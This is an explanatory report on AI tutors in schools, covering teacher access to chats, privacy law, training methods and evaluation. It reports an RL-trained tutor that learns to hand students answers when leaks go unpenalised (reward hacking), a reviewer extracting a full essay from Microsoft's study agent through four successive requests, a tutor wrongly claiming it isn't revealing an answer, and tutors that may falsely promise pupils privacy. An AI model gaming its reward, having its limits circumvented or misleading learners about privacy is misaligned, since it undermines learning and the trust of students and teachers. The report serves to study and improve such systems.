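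A mistaken judgment about a student does more harm once it is recorded. MRDash's overview page includes an indicator for students at risk. Suppose that 10 students in a year group of 100 will fail without help. The software flags 8 of them and, by mistake, 15 of the other 90, so only about one in three of the 23 flagged students needs help. If a flag prompts a teacher to stop at a desk and ask how the fractions are going, the 15 false alarms take a couple of minutes each, but if it goes into a file, 15 students are wrongly recorded as at risk.

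*Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026), a study of educators' views, describes how an AI can turn weak evidence into a label. The AI makes a tentative inference about a student, then presents it as a stable description. It may also present its own interpretation as a teacher's or counsellor's decision. The study's remedy is to keep weak signals tentative until the student confirms or corrects them. A dashboard could also replace the label with a task for the teacher, such as "Ask Sam why 3/4 ÷ 1/2 is more than one", which doesn't predict anything about Sam.

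Class totals don't single out individual pupils. A teacher who learns that 9 of 25 pupils can't explain why you flip the second fraction when dividing can reteach it the next day without knowing which nine. One MRDash instructor asked for this sort of view, showing the class's common questions and mistakes.

Totals can still expose individuals. If the count goes from nine to ten just after Sam finishes the exercise, the teacher can tell that Sam was the student added. *Learning Context* (2025), a research plan for AI that draws on information about learners, proposes several protections, including "blurring" detail to suit the teaching purpose and *differential privacy*.

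Differential privacy adds random noise to a total so that one pupil's data can barely affect what anyone sees. A number called ε sets its strength. Including or excluding one pupil can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. For a simple count, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε. With ε at 0.5, the factor is at most 1.65 and the standard deviation is 2.8, so a true count of 9 might easily appear as 7 or 12.

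That error matters little for a school district with 5,000 pupils, but it is a problem for a class of 25. The protection also weakens with each count, because the factors multiply. After ten such counts, one for each school day in a fortnight, the guaranteed limit is e^5, or about 148, which gives little protection. For one class, a cruder rule seems better, in which the page shows a topic only when at least five pupils are struggling with it and updates once a week.

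Letting learners choose which excerpts to send gives the teacher fewer but more useful chats, since each contains a question the learner wants answered. One MRDash instructor suggested letting students decide how much teachers see. But struggling students are often the least likely to ask for help, as Karabenick and Knapp found. The tutor could therefore prompt them when sharing would be useful, perhaps after two explanations have failed, by asking, "Do you want to show this part to your teacher?" Sharing also has to stay voluntary in practice, because if most of the class sends excerpts, a teacher may become suspicious of students who don't.

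A tutor can have separate modes for practice and testing. It helps in practice mode and stays silent in test mode, and only the test result reaches the gradebook. The Python course in Taipei worked in roughly this way. Storing practice data separately, where the gradebook software can't read it, makes it harder to accidentally break a promise that practice won't be graded.

*OptoAgent* (2026), a design for spotting possible eyesight problems from classroom video, shows how developers could build in such limits. It deletes the raw video soon after taking measurements from it, stores identities separately from the measurements, and permits no use of the data beyond vision screening. Advice to see an optician goes to the child's guardian, never to the teacher. The equivalent rule for a tutor would be to use practice data only to choose the next problem.

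A rule about who sees the practice record has to be built into the software around the language model, because a model doesn't reliably follow written instructions. Riahi and colleagues checked how well the 27 teachers' chatbots followed the rules their teachers had written, and 8 fell below the pass mark. A prompt instruction such as "never mention this chat in reports" might fail about as often.

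Separate tests take up lesson time, and pupils who freeze in them lose the benefit of months of calmer work. Deleting chats after 30 days, say, prevents the reuse years later that worries Taras, but it can also remove evidence a pupil needs. If the software deletes "I don't get why you flip it" in March but keeps the label "conceptual gap: fractions" until June, the pupil can no longer show that the confusion lasted five minutes. Labels should therefore expire no later than the chats that produced them. The school also needs a way to pause deletion when a pupil disputes a label or reports a problem with the tutor.

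For ordinary homework, a combination of designs looks better than any single one. The teacher would see who finished the set, which topics trouble the class, and whatever pupils choose to send. Chats and labels would be deleted after a few weeks, and grades would come from separate tests. This judgement is based on small studies, because nobody has compared such a combination with full teacher access in real classes.

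### When a fractions chat stops being about fractions

A pupil who gets used to confiding in a tutor may tell it about more than maths. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Learning Signals Become Safety Signals*, imagine a student who begins with a maths problem and goes on to describe bullying, avoiding school, or fear of how an adult will react. Letting parents read everything puts a child under surveillance for asking for help, but if nobody else can ever find out what was said, a child in serious trouble is left with only a chatbot for help.

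One proposal, *bounded confidentiality*, keeps ordinary tutoring private unless the student chooses to share it or there is credible danger. The tutor's response depends on what the student says, and Shi and DiFranzo describe a graduated set of responses. The examples in this table are invented.

| Response | What a pupil might type | What the tutor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a minimal record | "I don't get why you flip it" | Explain it, and tell nobody |
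| Help the student write to an adult | "I wish my teacher knew how lost I am" | Draft a note for the pupil to change, send or delete |
| Prompt an adult to offer care | "I feel sick every Sunday night about school" | Suggest to a trusted adult that they check in |
| Escalate to a responsible person nearby | "They said they'll hurt me after school today" | Alert the school's child-protection lead at once |

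The proposal is an untested argument, and its hardest part is identifying "credible danger". Plenty of teenagers type "my dad will kill me if I fail this" before a test, and a few of them have reason to be afraid. Real danger is much rarer than falling behind in maths, so even good software would raise mostly false alarms. Each false alarm breaks a promise to a pupil who was only exaggerating, but missing a real threat could leave a child in danger. A trained person should read the alerts, see only the relevant messages, and be on duty when children use the tutor, which is often at night.

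The software has to scan every message to find those that suggest danger. "Private" can therefore only mean that no person reads the chat unless something sets off an alert, and the tutor should tell pupils exactly that. A school would also have to define danger narrowly, because if it included being "at risk of failing", staff could again read the whole practice record.

*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* similarly aims for children to understand who may receive their information and why, and to have meaningful control over it in most situations, while still allowing some information to reach adults.

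### The case for grading the process

Some educators want teachers to see much more of how students work and use it in judging them. Chrysanthos Dellarocas, a professor of information systems at Boston University, argues for this at universities in the essay *AI Will Break Assessment Before It Fixes It* (Inside Higher Ed, 2026).

Universities have long graded what students hand in, because producing a good essay or problem set used to require the skill it was meant to demonstrate. AI has removed that requirement, so a good essay is now much weaker evidence of its writer's skill. Supervised exams and oral questioning are the obvious response, but they need staff and rooms, which small, wealthy universities have and large community colleges often don't. Online courses for adults with jobs and children can't easily require everyone to come to an exam hall. Dellarocas fears that employers will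 start to trust the university's name instead of the student's work.

Dellarocas instead proposes what a sports scout would call game tape, a record of someone performing over time, including the mistakes and improvement. AI could turn an essay's revision history into a timeline that the teacher can scan in 30 seconds. It could also ask each student three questions about their own work, which they would answer on video in five minutes. He estimates that reviewing the answers of 30 students would take 90 minutes, compared with six hours for oral exams. Ten small checks could replace one big exam, and instructors would still make the judgements.

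Others in education agree with much of this. Stanford Accelerator for Learning's *Measuring what matters* (2026) summarises a white paper, produced with the testing organisation ETS, which argues that assessment should move from isolated tests to continuous evidence of growth, and that people should be accountable for high-stakes decisions. *The Essay and Multiple-Choice Questionnaires Are Not Dead, But No Longer Enough* (Crawford, Fitzgerald and Taylor, 2026) argues that no single piece of work can now prove learning, and that teachers should weigh patterns of evidence over time, along with students' own reflections on how they learned.

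A test on the day the learner typed 3/8 would show only that they couldn't divide fractions, while a record of the process would show that they asked a sensible question, understood the answer and could explain it a week later.

Not all of these advocates want to grade everything. According to Shanks's *Assessment in the AI era* (2026), the white paper itself calls for stronger support "without turning every moment of learning into another layer of assessment". It also includes a warning that passively collecting data raises hard ethical questions. Dellarocas doesn't propose grading tutoring chats as such, but he comes close when he suggests that students hand in a log of their AI queries so that instructors can evaluate the students' judgement.

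### Gaming, borrowed help and unasked questions

Students who know that their process counts can fake it. Someone could have a chatbot write an essay, then type it out over three evenings with a few deliberate mistakes to correct. A fractions learner could enter 3/8 on purpose, ask a good question and then "discover" 3/2. *Reimagining Assessment in Practice* argues that students under automated evaluation learn to produce what the system recognises, and that surveillance leads them to "perform innocence".

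Dellarocas's video questions are a reasonable reply, since a student who faked the process will often struggle to explain it on the spot. They are weaker when the student answers from home and can read from another screen. A supervised conversation would fix that, but it would then provide most of the trustworthy evidence, leaving less reason to grade the earlier record.

The record also reflects both what the learner knows and the help they had. A tutor can allow for its own hints, as the arithmetic on guess rates showed, but not for help it never sees. A pupil who asks an engineer parent about flipping fractions leaves a clean record, while a pupil who has only the tutor to ask leaves one full of confusion. Grading those records would penalise the second pupil for having nobody at home who can help.

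One option is to grade the latest evidence or the improvement, so that early confusion doesn't lower the grade. If the learner produced the latest evidence without help, it is a test. Improvement is easy to game, because a pupil who deliberately gives wrong answers in September will appear to have improved a lot by December.

For a tutor, losing students' honest questions matters most. One student in the MRDash workshop predicted that using the summaries to detect plagiarism, in ways that affected grades, would set students against teachers and make students less willing to use AI tools. The evidence on how people behave when watched supports this prediction only indirectly.

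Defenders can point to places where people learn in public and still take risks. Shanks prefers evidence that the work itself produces, "visibly, with the learner's knowledge and participation", as in a design studio where students show and discuss prototypes. That seems better than secretly collecting data. But a studio is closer to excerpts that the learner sends than to a complete log, because students usually decide what to pin up and reviewers don't see every doubt that came first.

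Dellarocas's sporting comparison also supports separating practice from assessment, though he doesn't make that distinction. Game tape shows matches, which players expect scouts to judge, and leaves out the training sessions where they can fail at a new move. A course could do the same by announcing several small tasks that count, recording how students do them, and leaving out the tutoring. That would keep most of what he wants, including more evidence than one exam provides and a workload that a large college can manage. Teachers would lose the evidence of how students practise, but students would have practised differently anyway if they knew it counted.

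### What the law allows

The European Union's AI Act treats some uses of AI in education as *high-risk*. Schools can still use these systems, subject to requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk and human oversight. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the Act's list, which includes software used to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should get, or detect cheating in tests.

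The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify tutors by whether their use is formative or summative. A tutor that gives feedback and adjusts the difficulty of its problems should not count as high-risk. A learning assistant that writes end-of-unit reports is high-risk if teachers use the reports to help decide grades, even though it also gives students feedback. An app that a student uses by choice is not high-risk unless it leads to a recognised certificate.

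The legal category depends on the purpose the provider intends, and the provider can't escape it just by having a person approve the result. A school that turns a practice tutor into a grading tool on its own initiative may take on the provider's duties under another article of the Act. The European Commission would assess linked parts of a product as one system when their combined output materially influences a decision, so storing practice and grading data separately helps only if the practice data doesn't feed the grade.

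The Act's wording leaves it unclear which tutors are high-risk. It covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", which seems to include any tutor that chooses the next problem. The draft guidelines interpret this narrowly, but elsewhere they class as high-risk a system that works out the most suitable training module for a student to take next. A tutor that moves a pupil from fractions to percentages could therefore be classed either way. The Commission released the draft for comment in May 2026, three months after the deadline in the Act.

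An amending law postponed the duties for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists education among the areas affected. Meanwhile, a school in the EU that uses an AI system to grade must still follow data-protection law, which requires a clear purpose for personal data and forbids keeping it longer than that purpose requires.

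The ban on inferring emotions in education is already in force, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Commission interprets it as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. A tutor therefore can't use a webcam to decide that a pupil is bored. It can still notice the words "this is stupid, I give up", and a good tutor would respond to them.

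American law regulates access to student records more than it regulates grading. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 lets parents inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones. These rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college. Schools can share records with staff who have a legitimate educational interest, and with companies that work under the school's control. FERPA does not prohibit teachers from grading practice.

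Whether a tutoring chat is an education record depends partly on whether the school, or a company acting for it, "maintains" it. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court decided that papers pupils mark for one another in class aren't yet education records, partly because "maintain" suggests that an institution keeps the record. A chat that is deleted at the end of the lesson looks like those papers, but a log that a company stores for the school under a pupil's name looks much more like a record, which a parent could ask to read. An American school therefore can't safely promise a twelve-year-old that their parents will never see a saved chat. It can keep fewer records, but it mustn't destroy any that a parent has already asked to inspect.

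The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Regulators have let schools consent on parents' behalf when the data serves only an educational purpose. A revised rule, which companies had to follow by April 2026, bars them from keeping children's data indefinitely and requires a written policy on when they delete it. Many states add their own limits, such as California's ban on selling pupils' information.

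In England, by contrast, the Department for Education's product safety standards for generative AI call for suppliers to log what pupils type and what the product replies. Products should also alert a supervisor when a pupil looks for harmful content or discloses something that suggests they are in danger. The standards are guidance for suppliers and schools, but schools have statutory duties to keep children safe, which include monitoring what happens on their systems.

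These safety requirements don't make teachers read ordinary questions about fractions. A product could send alerts to the school's safeguarding lead and keep everything else off the teacher's dashboard, much as Shi and DiFranzo propose. Giving every teacher the full log would probably meet the monitoring requirement too, and it is easier to build.

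## How tutoring models are trained

Even if a school has settled who can read a student's chats with a tutor and whether they count toward a grade, practice may still feel like a test if the tutor answers every message with another question. Other tutors make the opposite mistake and give the answer immediately. Both behaviors come largely from how developers trained the model and what instructions they gave it.

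### Why a helpful model gives the answer

Developers first train a chatbot to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. They then train it on examples of good replies and on people's judgements about which of two replies is better. Someone who types "What's 3/4 ÷ 1/2?" usually wants 3/2, so people tend to prefer a reply that gives it with clear working over "What have you tried so far?"

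Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, measured how often general-purpose models give away the answer even when prompted to tutor without revealing it. Each model taught a smaller language model that played the student. GPT-4o gave the answer away in 35% of conversations. The largest version of Qwen2.5, an open Chinese model, did so in 61%, against 29% for a version a tenth of its size. The smaller Qwen model could solve only about two thirds of the problems, so it may sometimes have withheld the answer because it couldn't work it out.

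Newer models also leak answers. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored tutors on how well they avoid this, with higher scores being better. GPT-5.1 scored 52 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 80. OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since.

### Instructions, and the study modes that rely on them

The easiest remedy is a *system prompt*, instructions the model receives before the learner's first message. When OpenAI launched study mode in 2025, it said the mode ran on custom instructions written with teachers and scientists. It accepted some inconsistent behaviour so that it could change the instructions quickly, and planned to train the tutoring behaviour into its main models later.

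Microsoft's Study and Learn is a similar agent inside its Copilot chatbot, for learners aged 13 and over. Microsoft says it is based on adaptive scaffolding (help that fits the learner and shrinks over time), productive struggle, active learning, and applying knowledge in new contexts. The earlier *Learning Science Foundation and the Study and Learn Agent* described an agent that "deliberately holds back answers". The later *Learning science foundation* also covers when the agent should help, and treats misconceptions as useful signals. In schools, the agent opens by default in each new conversation, but students can switch to ordinary Copilot if the school allows it.

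Microsoft explained its reasoning in a 2026 white paper that calls the pillars architectural constraints. In the essay *Microsoft's Study and Learn Whitepaper Review*, a former Microsoft education engineer disputes that phrase, arguing that the pillars are sentences in a prompt for a model that tends to finish the task because of its training. The white paper describes nine rounds of evaluation and a growing list of rules, such as to keep guiding learners who try to bypass the questions.

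The reviewer tested the agent by asking it four times in a row to make some writing stronger. No single reply looked like ghostwriting, but together the four produced a 1,000-word essay. The reviewer's university switched the agent off for every student and is now reopening it to selected groups. Microsoft has since closed many of the gaps.

One tester's experience can't show how often ordinary students would get an essay this way, but it does show that an evaluation with cooperative learners can miss the problem. Adak and colleagues make the same point when they separate leaks that come from ordinary helpfulness from leaks under deliberate pressure. The reviewer's contrast between prompt and architecture leaves out further training, which changes the model itself but still produces only a tendency. As with access to the practice record, a firm limit has to sit in software outside the model,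 for example a check that blocks any reply containing 3/2 before the learner's first attempt.

### Copying good tutors

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. For a tutor, the obvious examples are transcripts of people tutoring, but few good ones are public. MathDial, a common substitute, is a set of conversations between crowd workers acting as tutors and GPT-3.5 acting as the student.

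A model trained to imitate human tutors also learns their shortcuts. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the human tutors' replies in MathDial. The model's score on a ten-point teaching rubric fell from 7.2 to 4.7, and it gave strategic hints in only 21% of its replies. Many of the human tutors had simply told the student to try again, and some had become frustrated.

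Fine-tuning can make a model worse at the subject it teaches. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on synthetic tutoring conversations, its score on a standard set of school maths problems fell from 87% to 80%. Adak and colleagues conclude that a model trained this way learns the form of tutoring but not how to weigh one teaching goal against another.

Google has put more resources into the approach with LearnLM, its version of Gemini for teaching. It has used experts playing students, a mixture of synthetic and human-collected data, and people's preferences between replies. According to its 2024 paper on the project, Google trained the model to follow whatever teaching instructions a developer or teacher supplies, rather than building in one idea of good teaching. A teacher could then ask for explanations before questions, and the model should comply more reliably than one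 without this training. Vanacore and colleagues report that when LearnLM drafted messages for human tutors on the maths platform Eedi, the tutors passed more than three quarters without major changes.

### Rewarding the learner's next answer

Scarlatos and colleagues wanted to train on what a reply does for the student, and not only on how it reads. They collected several possible replies to the same student message from human tutors, GPT-4o and two small models. They then scored each reply:

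Score = w × y + (1 − w) × r

A knowledge-tracing model uses the conversation to predict y, the chance that the student's next answer will be right. GPT-4o awards the rubric mark r, which is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rubric covers accuracy, whether the reply moves the student forward, and guidance, which includes giving hints, withholding the final answer and encouraging the student. The weight w, normally 0.5, sets the balance between y and r.

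When one reply scored more than 0.1 higher than another, the two became a *preference pair*. Training on about 9,700 pairs, using a method called direct preference optimisation, made the small model more likely to write replies like the higher-scoring ones.

The trained model's replies had an average predicted chance of success of 0.65, against 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. The model matched GPT-4o on the rubric. Two university students who rated 50 moments from the conversations also preferred the trained model, but they barely agreed about which reply would lead to a right answer, so their ratings are weak evidence on that point.

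No real student took part, so the gain from 0.49 to 0.65 is in a prediction about simulated students. This kind of prediction was much less accurate on real Khanmigo conversations.

In one example, a student was working out the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell at $30 for half a dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and told the student to recalculate the total, which gave a predicted chance of 0.59 that the student would answer correctly. The trained model instead asked, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?", and the chance rose to 0.84. Breaking a problem into steps is good teaching when the student is lost, but it also makes a right answer more likely from any student.

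### Rewarding success after the conversation

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues scored whole conversations, using *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries things out and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Their tutor, the smaller Qwen2.5 model, held eight conversations with a simulated student about the same problem. When each one ended, the student model tried the problem eight times, and software computed this reward:

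Reward = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

The success score r_sol is the share of those eight attempts that are correct. Other language models judge the conversation, with one prompt about leaked answers and another about style. r_ped is 1 if every verdict is favourable. Otherwise it is 0, and the penalty λ is subtracted from the score. With six correct attempts and λ at 0.75, an accepted conversation scores 0.75 and a rejected one scores 0.

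The table shows how the penalty changed the tutor. The gain is the percentage-point rise in the student's success rate from before the conversation to after it.

| Tutor | Student's gain | Conversations that leaked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
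| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

When training didn't penalize giving away the answer, the tutor learned to tell it to the student. The simulated student takes its final test on the same problem and can still see the conversation, so it can succeed by copying. The measured gains therefore overstate learning for any tutor that reveals answers. LearnLM almost never revealed them, and the simulated student barely improved. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that LearnLM holds back too much, though a child might make better use of its hints than the small language model that played the student.

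If the penalty λ is greater than 1, a conversation that teaches nothing but passes the judges always scores higher than one that a judge rejects, even if the student gets everything right after the rejected one. This is because an accepted conversation can't score below 0, and a rejected one can't score above 1 − λ.

One conversation that the team prints as an example of good guidance shows that a model can sound like a good tutor while giving a wrong answer. In the problem, someone presses the square-root key by mistake instead of the squaring key and gets 9. They must have entered 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor says the answer is 81, claims it isn't giving the answer away, and then praises the student for working it out alone. The judges' prompts cover leaks and style, so the mistake could only have shown up in the success score.

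### Students who aren't real

These methods depend on the simulated student behaving like a learner. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues told theirs that "it is best if you collaborate with the teacher", but real pupils may be less cooperative, such as those in Tennessee who typed "idk" to Khanmigo.

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real ones, using conversations between middle-school pupils and human tutors on Eedi. GPT-4.1, given a prompt adapted from the Dinucu-Jianu study, made the same kind of move as the real pupil, such as answering or asking for help, about half the time. When the real pupil had made an error, it made the same error only 2% of the time. Models fine-tuned on real pupils' messages matched the kind of move two thirds of the time, but still reproduced the error in fewer than one case in ten.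 A tutor trained on such simulated students may rarely encounter wrong answers that come from the reasoning a real child would use.

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to simulate learners, using real people's records in chess, English writing and maths. They trained one model on many learners, then adjusted a copy to each of 60 individuals. In chess, the copies predicted a player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 with the player's history in its prompt. They then used the model trained on many learners to train a chess tutor, rewarding it when its advice led the simulated player to a better move.

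Experienced players judged 90% of this tutor's replies free of misleading errors, compared with 72% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. They also rated this tutor's guidance higher (3.31 against 3.08 out of 5). The comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-5.4, because this tutor's reward also included separate checks on teaching style and on whether the tutor described the board correctly. Those checks could explain much of the gain in accuracy.

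The learner simulators have a further problem. One of the two tests they had to pass was whether they reached the right answer after guidance, regardless of how the real learner would have reacted. In chess, they reached it 91% of the time. This test rewards simulators for being easy to teach, which real learners often aren't.

In PEARL, Chang and colleagues specified which skills each simulated student had mastered, along with traits such as attention and perseverance. A judge scores each conversation on eight qualities, including accuracy, answer leaks, Socratic guidance and emotional support, and a penalty discourages needlessly long conversations. In tests with simulated students, training raised the model's average score from 69 to 84, below Gemini 3 Flash at 90. Despite the penalty, conversations grew from 5.3 rounds to 6.9, perhaps because a tutor that stops giving answers away needs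 more time.

### Two replies to "I don't get why you flip it"

Suppose a tutor is choosing between a check question and an explanation. The question is "How many halves make one whole?" The explanation is "One whole contains two halves, so any amount contains twice as many halves as wholes. That's why dividing by 1/2 is the same as multiplying by 2." The numbers below are invented, but the formulas are real.

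People rating responses for general helpfulness would probably prefer the explanation, since the learner asked why. A model fine-tuned on transcripts would tend to do whatever the human tutors did at similar moments.

Nearly every learner can say "two", so y, the predicted chance of a correct next answer, might be 0.9. Averaged with a rubric mark of 0.9, this gives the question a score of 0.90. The explanation sets no task, so there is no next answer to predict. Scarlatos and colleagues left turns without a labelled task out of their data. If a developer counted the missing prediction as zero, the explanation would score only 0.50 even with a perfect rubric mark.

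Adding a question to the explanation helps, but the choice of question matters. "So why is the answer bigger than 3/4?" would show whether the learner had understood, but many would get it wrong. With y at 0.4 and a perfect rubric mark, a reply that asks it scores 0.70, less than one that asks "How many halves make one whole?"

The whole-conversation reward can point the other way. Say the simulated student gets five of eight attempts right after a conversation built on questions, and seven of eight after one that includes the explanation. With λ at 0.75, the rewards look like this:

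| Conversation | Judges accept | One verdict is a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Built on questions | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| Includes the explanation | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The explanation scores higher than the questions if both conversations pass. The leak judge's instructions let a tutor clarify a point the student doesn't get, so a two-sentence explanation should pass. But the style judge checks whether the student does most of the talking, and must reject a tutor who dominates. Each conversation gets four verdicts. If the questions always passed and each verdict on the explanation had a one in ten chance of being a rejection, about a third of the explaining conversations would get at least one rejection and fail, which would be just enough to cancel the explanation's advantage.

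A training signal is likely to favour constant questioning if it scores every turn, gives credit only for turns that set a task, and doesn't penalise length. This is an inference. Scarlatos and colleagues did find that their trained model was more likely to ask questions and set simpler tasks, but they scored single replies, and nobody studied the tutor over whole conversations with learners. If the inference is right, a tutor could feel like an endless easy quiz even though its developers never meant it to assess anyone.

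### What to reward instead

Vanacore and colleagues report that expert human tutors tend to start with indirect cues, then give direct help when the student reaches an impasse. So training shouldn't give a fixed reward bonus to either questions or explanations. A student who says "I don't get why you flip it" seems to have reached an impasse, which supports the earlier advice to explain and then set a new problem.

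Ideally, training would reward a tutor when the learner later succeeds without help. A developer could test the learner on 5/6 ÷ 1/3 some days afterwards, without access to the chat. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues accept that a delayed test is the true measure of learning, but use success straight after the conversation as a stand-in. With a delayed test, it is hard to tell which of thirty messages caused a result a week later. Adak and colleagues note that scores for each turn are easy to learn from but also easy to game, while delayed results measure learning more closely but are noisy. A workable compromise is to train on quick scores, then check with real learners that tutors with higher scores also produce better delayed results, and drop the score if they don't.

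The training signal should also leave room for wrong attempts. Scoring a tutor on whether the learner's next answer is correct penalizes it for setting the hard problems that productive failure depends on. This penalty goes away if the score instead depends on how well the learner does on a matching problem at the end.

A tutor's comments should be about the learner's work. The 2025 rubric gives credit for encouraging the student, and PEARL's judge gives credit for emotional support. "You're so clever!" might earn credit from both, although Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback helps less when it contains praise. A better criterion would give credit for naming what the learner did, as in "You've remembered the rule, and you've spotted that nobody explained it."

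None of these rewards covers what the tutor tells learners about privacy. A tutor may answer "Can my teacher see this?" with "No, this is just between us", which sounds supportive but may be false. The model can't know a school's settings unless the software puts them in its instructions. Developers could write practice conversations with different settings, reward the reply that matches the settings given, and reward "I don't know, so ask your teacher before you share anything private" when none are given. This needs no simulated learning, because the right answer is known beforehand.

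### When learners' chats become training data

Improving simulated students requires examples of real students' mistakes, which come from chats in which learners thought they were getting help. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers students' questions, developed using 2,588 past exchanges from a calculus course forum at EPFL, a Swiss university. Five instructors judged that about 75% of its answers to 150 test questions were correct, and in 36% of cases rated them as good as or better than the instructor's.

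The university's ethics board approved the research. One student wrote "I am a little (a lot) lost", and the sentence appears in a published paper. The team also used GPT-4o, another company's model, to translate the posts from French. The students wrote these posts on a forum that their classmates could read, but a private tutoring chat is likely to contain more that the learner would not want repeated.

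Removing names from students' records reduces the privacy risk of training on them but doesn't eliminate it. StudentSim built its 60 simulators of individual students from anonymous records in public datasets shared for research. If a school's supplier built a simulator from a named account, it would own a model that reproduces that child's mistakes on request, which would reveal more than a list of scores. Deleting the original chats after 30 days wouldn't delete what the model had learned from them.

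Consent to be tutored should therefore not count as consent to training. When American regulators revised the children's privacy rule in 2025, they concluded that companies need a parent's separate consent to pass children's data to others to train AI. To ask fairly, a company would make the request before the first chat, explain what it will train and whether people will read the messages, and keep the tutor working just as well for learners who refuse. Consent should cover only future chats, because learners wrote their earlier messages under the old promise.

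Many families will refuse, and those who agree may differ from those who don't, so the resulting tutor could suit some learners better than others. Developers can replace some of the missing data by paying volunteers who know from the start that they are producing training data. The bargaining-game experiments suggest that people behave differently when they know this, so the volunteers' confusion may differ somewhat from that of a child doing homework.

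## How to test whether a tutor supports learning

A developer who trains a tutor on quick scores needs a separate way to find out whether people learn from it. Researchers call this *model evaluation*, which tests the tutor rather than the learner. Evaluations range from tests that take an afternoon and need no learners to the strongest kind, which takes months and thousands of learners.

Most published work uses the easier tests. Adak and colleagues sorted 88 studies by the strongest claim about learners that each could support. In 76, researchers had at least rated the quality of the teaching. In ten they had measured learning in real people, and in one they had tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the 88 studies weren't designed to show learning, so these counts aren't failure rates.

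### Rating the replies

The quickest way to test a tutor is to show it a conversation in which a student has just made a mistake, then have a person or another AI rate its next reply. A fixed set of such tests is called a *benchmark*.

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on seven tasks, from solving school maths problems to finding the first wrong step in a student's work. The researchers also trained a small model to score the teaching quality of replies. They tested it on 482 examples in which an expert teacher had improved a novice's reply, and it ranked the expert's version higher 84% of the time. General-purpose models used as judges did so less than 70% of the time.

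The results showed that a model can be good at solving maths problems without being good at teaching maths. A Qwen model built for maths solved 88% of the problems, but the scoring model rated its replies above a human teacher's in only 6% of cases. LearnLM solved 94%, and its replies were rated above the teacher's in 64% of cases. Both models are now old.

The score depends on someone's judgment of what good teaching looks like, though. Macina and colleagues trained their scoring model to prefer replies that asked a leading question or probed the student's understanding, and to mark down replies that contained part of the solution. In the test set, novices tended to give away answers and experts tended to ask questions, so the 84% may mostly show that the scoring model can distinguish between the two.

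Other benchmarks use longer lists of criteria. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) has separate marking criteria for each of 1,490 examples at the level of American high-school courses. MRBench has human ratings of 1,596 replies from people and models. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) lists MRBench's eight dimensions: whether a reply identifies the mistake, locates it, reveals the answer, gives guidance, makes the next step clear, fits the conversation, has a good tone and sounds human.

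The 2026 benchmarks evaluate the conversation in more detail. *SIT-Eval* (2026) generates whole dialogues and uses an AI judge, which is 84.4% accurate, to check each tutor turn against twelve rules. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) labels every turn for features such as answer leakage and corrective tone. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) describes a judge that compares a reply with a model answer and checks whether the reply follows the teaching principles in the tutor's instructions, such as challenge, explanation or feedback.

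AI judges make this testing affordable but need checking. According to *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), ratings from Prometheus 2, an open model built for judging, correlated poorly, and often negatively, with human ratings on MRBench. In a 2025 competition to automate four such ratings, the best entries scored about 0.58 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

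Good ratings are also becoming common. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) found that replies from the better models scored close to those of expert tutors and well above those of novices. Ratings can still rule out bad tutors, but they are becoming less useful for choosing between two decent ones.

### Simulated students

A developer can use a simulated student to test a whole conversation. The developer can also test two tutors with the same student, who has the same knowledge and gives the same wrong answer each time, which isn't possible with a real learner. Simulation works well when the developer knows the right outcome beforehand, for example when checking whether a tutor gives away the answer after the student's fourth request.

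Simulating students with AI is a poor test of learning, because simulated students make mistakes that real students wouldn't and recover from them too easily. Adak and colleagues also describe "fake confusion", in which the model playing the student knows the answer and only acts lost. They warn of circularity when one AI plays the student and a similar AI judges the result. Simulated students also can't show what it is like to feel watched, because they have no teacher or school report to worry about.

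### What students do with the feedback

Once a tutor is in use, its logs show what real learners do with its help. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studies 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at Berkeley. An AI tutor wrote feedback whenever a submission failed a check, and students could resubmit without limit or penalty.

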